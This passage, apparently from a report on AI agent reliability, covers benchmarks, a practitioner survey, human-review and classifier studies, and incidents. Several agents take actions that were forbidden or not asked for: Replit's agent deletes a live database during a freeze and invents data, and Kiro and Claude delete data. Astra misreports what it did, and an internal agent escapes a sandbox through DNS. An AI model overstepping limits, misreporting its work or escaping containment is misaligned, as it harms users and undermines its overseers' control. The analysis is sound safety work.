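#### A test that ignores the agent's wording

Better evidence comes from tests that reword the task and score only what the agent did. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gave agents 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checked the outcome, for instance whether the cheapest flight had a confirmed booking in the right name. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original instructions and 88.1% with the most heavily altered ones. The success rate for agents using GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

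The scoring program never read the agents' replies, so a strict comparison of those replies cannot explain this drop. Besides rewording the task, the heavier level of changes also added irrelevant details and had the user correct themselves partway through. The lighter level only swapped synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the requirements. According to Gupta, the steeper part of the drop came at this lighter level, which suggests that wording alone had an effect.

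The experiment covered only 20 tasks and ran each combination of settings twice. The drop for Gemini amounts to 14 more failures in 160 runs. Gupta also claims that single-run success rates overstate reliability by 20–40%, but the largest gap in the published results by type of task is between 87.5% for one run and 75% for two successes in a row.

Gupta's comparison of two scaffolds is just as uncertain. One had the model reason before each action, and the other, Reflexion, also had it reflect on its failures and adjust its approach. Given the heavily altered instructions, Gemini succeeded in 90.0% of runs with the simpler scaffold and 86.3% with Reflexion. Gupta concludes from this difference of three runs out of 80 that simpler scaffolds are more robust. A difference that small doesn't show that reflection makes an agent more sensitive to wording, but the results also give no sign that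 reflection helps.

#### Rewordings that change the task

A drop in success can also mislead if the new wording asks for something slightly different. One of the Princeton team's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names Paris, which saves the agent a step. Other rewordings could just as easily make a question harder. The team's procedure discards very short rewordings, but the researchers don't describe any check that the meaning stayed the same.

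On GAIA, their test of altered data formats included mechanical changes to the question itself, such as removing capital letters or adding "please" and "thank you". Most models performed well with these changes but less well with GPT-4o's free rewordings. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from small shifts in meaning or emphasis rather than from surface style. The shop would still have to deal with such shifts, because its customers' messages contain them too.

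Some prompt sensitivity remains when agents are scored by outcome, though most recent models showed little of it on τ-bench, where the agent's options are limited. To measure what remains, a tester would need rewordings that people have checked, a score based on the agent's actions, and many runs of each wording. For the refund agent, a tester could run each of ten versions of the kettle request fifty times and count how many runs end in a card refund.

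## Agents in use: surveys, incidents and working practice

Companies that use agents, unlike researchers running a benchmark, can lose money when an agent fails. They have to decide which jobs to trust agents with, what to let them access and how closely to check the results. These choices, and the accidents that follow some of them, provide evidence about unpredictability that laboratory tests can't.

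### What teams with working agents report

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. They analysed the 86 survey responses about systems already in use or on trial, some with over a million daily users.

Most of these agents take few steps before a person intervenes. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said no more than about ten, and 47% said fewer than five. Interviewed teams attributed these limits to the difficulty of the problems, the time each step takes, and the variability of the model's planning. Frequent stops also limit how far errors can compound. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake.

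People do much of the checking. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% have experts, operators or users check the outputs, 52% use a model as a judge and 42% use programs that apply fixed rules. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams depend primarily on people, but respondents could choose several methods, so the percentages don't establish which one they relied on most. Two of the interviewed teams combine methods. A model judge scores its confidence in each response, and an expert reviews the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can reveal mistakes that received high confidence scores.

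Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. Programmers can compile an agent's code and test it within minutes, but a team whose agent prepares insurance requests may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or the money doesn't arrive.

When asked for their top priority, 38% of respondents chose "core technical performance", 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Pan and colleagues cite this result when they describe reliability as the main difficulty, but the "core technical performance" category also includes robustness and the ability to handle more users.

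The interviews also showed that changing models can make an agent less predictable, a problem that repeated runs of one model cannot detect. Teams adjust their prompts and scaffolds to a particular model's behavior, and these can stop working with a newer model even if it is more capable. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

With 60 answers, the survey's 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, even before any bias in who replied. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and the analysis doesn't include teams whose agents failed before launch. Pan and colleagues establish what developers thought they had to do in 2025, but not how well it worked, because they didn't measure how reliable the agents were.

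### What each restriction gives up

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows, in which designers set the order of the main steps in advance. Teams also restricted their agents by limiting tools and permissions and requiring human approval. The second example in the table is the invented refund agent, and the others come from Pan and colleagues' interviews.

| Restriction | Example | Freedom given up |
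|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | An insurance agent looks up coverage, reviews medical need, then identifies risks | Reordering the steps or adding one for an unusual case |
| Typed tool, which accepts only inputs of a set kind | A refund tool accepts an order number and either "card" or "credit" | Splitting a refund between the two |
| Permission limit | An agent that investigates outages can read live systems but only write bug reports | Fixing the fault it has found |
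| Human approval | Engineers carry out the actions an agent recommends | Acting at once, or when nobody is on duty |

Some of these limits are firmer than others, because the interviewed teams restricted their agents partly through prompts and partly through the tools they provided. Pan and colleagues don't report how many of the sixteen workflows rely on the model to follow instructions and how many use a program to set the order of the steps.

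Permissions can also be too broad. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, so the agent couldn't do anything that person was not allowed to do. This offers little protection when the person's own rights allow serious damage. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, a Japanese trade press article, describes an Amazon engineer who used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in a cloud cost-tracking tool. Kiro had an operator's permissions and chose to delete and rebuild the live environment, which took the tool offline in one Chinese region for 13 hours.

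Another option is to let the agent choose its own steps but confine it to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a set plan, and it used a sandbox with automatic checks before any change could reach the live version. This restricts the agent less than a fixed workflow does, but it only suits work that can be copied and checked. A refund agent, for example, can practise on a copy of the shop's records, but it eventually has to pay real customers.

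Pan and colleagues say that organisations deliberately trade capability for control. This fits Perrier and Bennett's conjecture about stability and breadth, although the organisations did not test whether they could have had both capability and control.

### How carefully people check

Software can pause an agent until someone clicks "approve", but it can't ensure that the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks each tool call before it runs, caught 89%.

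According to @IT's account of the same experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most of those are probably harmless, which may be why people stop reading them.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers' own code was not at risk, which may have made them careless, though they also knew they were being assessed. The classifier is an imperfect verifier too, since it missed about one dangerous command in nine.

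How well people check an agent's work makes a large difference over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and a person reviews its work after every ten steps and corrects any error they notice. If the reviewer notices 90% of the faulty batches, the task ends without an error about 91% of the time. If the reviewer notices only 13.6% of them, the figure is 42%, hardly better than the 37% with no review at all. An expert reading a finished report may do much better than a programmer clicking through permission requests, but a team that relies on human review needs to measure how often its reviewers notice errors.

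Asking for human approval less often, and at better-chosen points, might help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. However, an agent's record of reliability may not hold after its model is upgraded.

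#### Interventions at OpenAI

Some agents now work for much longer than those in the 2025 survey. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and a growing number of its researchers were running four or more coding agents at once.

Over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out the uncertain cases.

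The finding covers only tasks that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often agents fail. OpenAI doesn't say what the interventions were for. A researcher might have corrected a mistake, answered a question or had a better idea halfway through, and only a correction clearly points to unreliable behaviour. OpenAI interprets the finding to mean that agents still need a lot of human steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks. If that is right, its success rates measure agents and researchers working together, and an agent left alone would do worse.

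### Instructions and enforced limits in three incidents

Incident reports are a poor way to estimate how often agents fail. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data-security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. To turn that count into a rate, we would need to know how many times agents did similar work without harm and how many accidents nobody reported.

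The number of incidents caused by agents is uncertain. In October 2026, for example, a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality TV series. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system, without ruling out the agent. Incidents can still show which safeguards failed, and whether those safeguards were written instructions for the model or limits in the software around it.

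#### Replit's agent deletes a database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

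The freeze appears to have been only an instruction. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying that there is "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, and that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this. He also said that he had told it eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". @IT takes "this" to mean changing the code, but in The Register's account the remark follows a description of a different problem, a database that the agent had filled with invented people. In either case, repeating the instruction did not make the agent obey it.

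The safeguard that worked was Replit's rollback function, software that returns a project to an earlier state. Lemkin used it to recover the data, although the agent had written that this was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback covers database changes.

The agent also wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model produces such an explanation the same way as any other reply, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

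Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said that it "should never be possible". The company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and starting work on a planning-only mode. The separation is the strongest of these changes because an agent with no access to the live database while it works on the app can damage only test data if it ignores an instruction. The planning mode would be equally strong if it removed the agent's ability to write files, but not if it relied on an instruction not to write them.

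#### Operator buys eggs

Operator was an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a reporter asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen from the delivery service Instacart for $31.43, including fees and a tip, without asking him. He had logged in to his grocery accounts so it could search them, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards.

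OpenAI's policy was that Operator should ask for confirmation before a purchase, but whether it did so depended on the model. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes the instruction to ask "before the final step of any task with external side effects". OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, on 607 test tasks, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. If that rate applied independently to every purchase, there would be about an even chance that at least one of eight purchases would go through without confirmation. OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which is consistent with the test results.

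Confirmations still helped. Without safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 typical prompts. Five of them were hard to undo or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from such errors by about 90%, which in Perrier and Bennett's terms reduced the errors without eliminating them.

Software also limited what Operator could do. OpenAI blocked it from some websites, and on others a "watch mode" paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator kept shopping after the reporter walked away from his computer, so watch mode evidently did not cover Instacart. Removing his saved cards would also have prevented the purchase, whatever the model did.

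A general software check is harder to build for a browser agent's purchases than for the refund agent's refunds. The shop can put a check in its one refund tool, whereas Operator's software would have to recognise the final "buy" button on any website. This may be why OpenAI left the decision to the model. When the company moved Operator to a newer model, o3, it again relied partly on training. OpenAI says it fine-tuned the new version on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse.

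#### Claude deletes lecture notes

In late 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, he found a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox.

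Only the wording of the request limited the job to page numbers. The agent could also delete files, which the job did not require. As with Replit, a copy that did not depend on the agent saved the data. Unlike Replit's agent, Claude reported the deletion accurately and suggested using Dropbox to restore the files.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its limits

Each of these agents went beyond what its user had asked for. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because the model did the same in tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes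 continued a task without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done.

This could be unpredictability, with the model asking for permission on some runs and not on others. But training could also have made it persistent, and a model that pushed through every obstacle would be easy to predict but still unsafe to release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

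A third possibility is that the inaccurate reports were deceptive. That would mean the model produced them because they misled the user, perhaps in pursuit of an aim the user didn't share. OpenAI described the behaviour as deceptive, but a false report can also be a mistake. Operator, for example, gave the price of the eggs as $19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees.

Repeated tests could help separate these explanations. If the model exceeded its limits on nearly every run of the same task, chance variation would be a poor explanation. If it were making honest mistakes in its reports, it should sometimes report breaches it had not committed, as well as omit ones it had. If it nearly always omitted its breaches, but reported them accurately when told that someone would check the logs, that would point to deception. The press reports don't include results of this kind,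 and OpenAI says it is still investigating why the model got worse.

Which scaffold to choose depends on the explanation. Voting can help if an agent oversteps on a minority of runs, but not if it does so consistently. A permission limit works in both cases, provided it has no gaps.

Another OpenAI model, an internal research model rather than GPT-6.1 Astra, found such a gap on 20 September 2026. It was supposed to be training without internet access, but Mint reports that an agent running on it used a weakness in the handling of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more safeguards.
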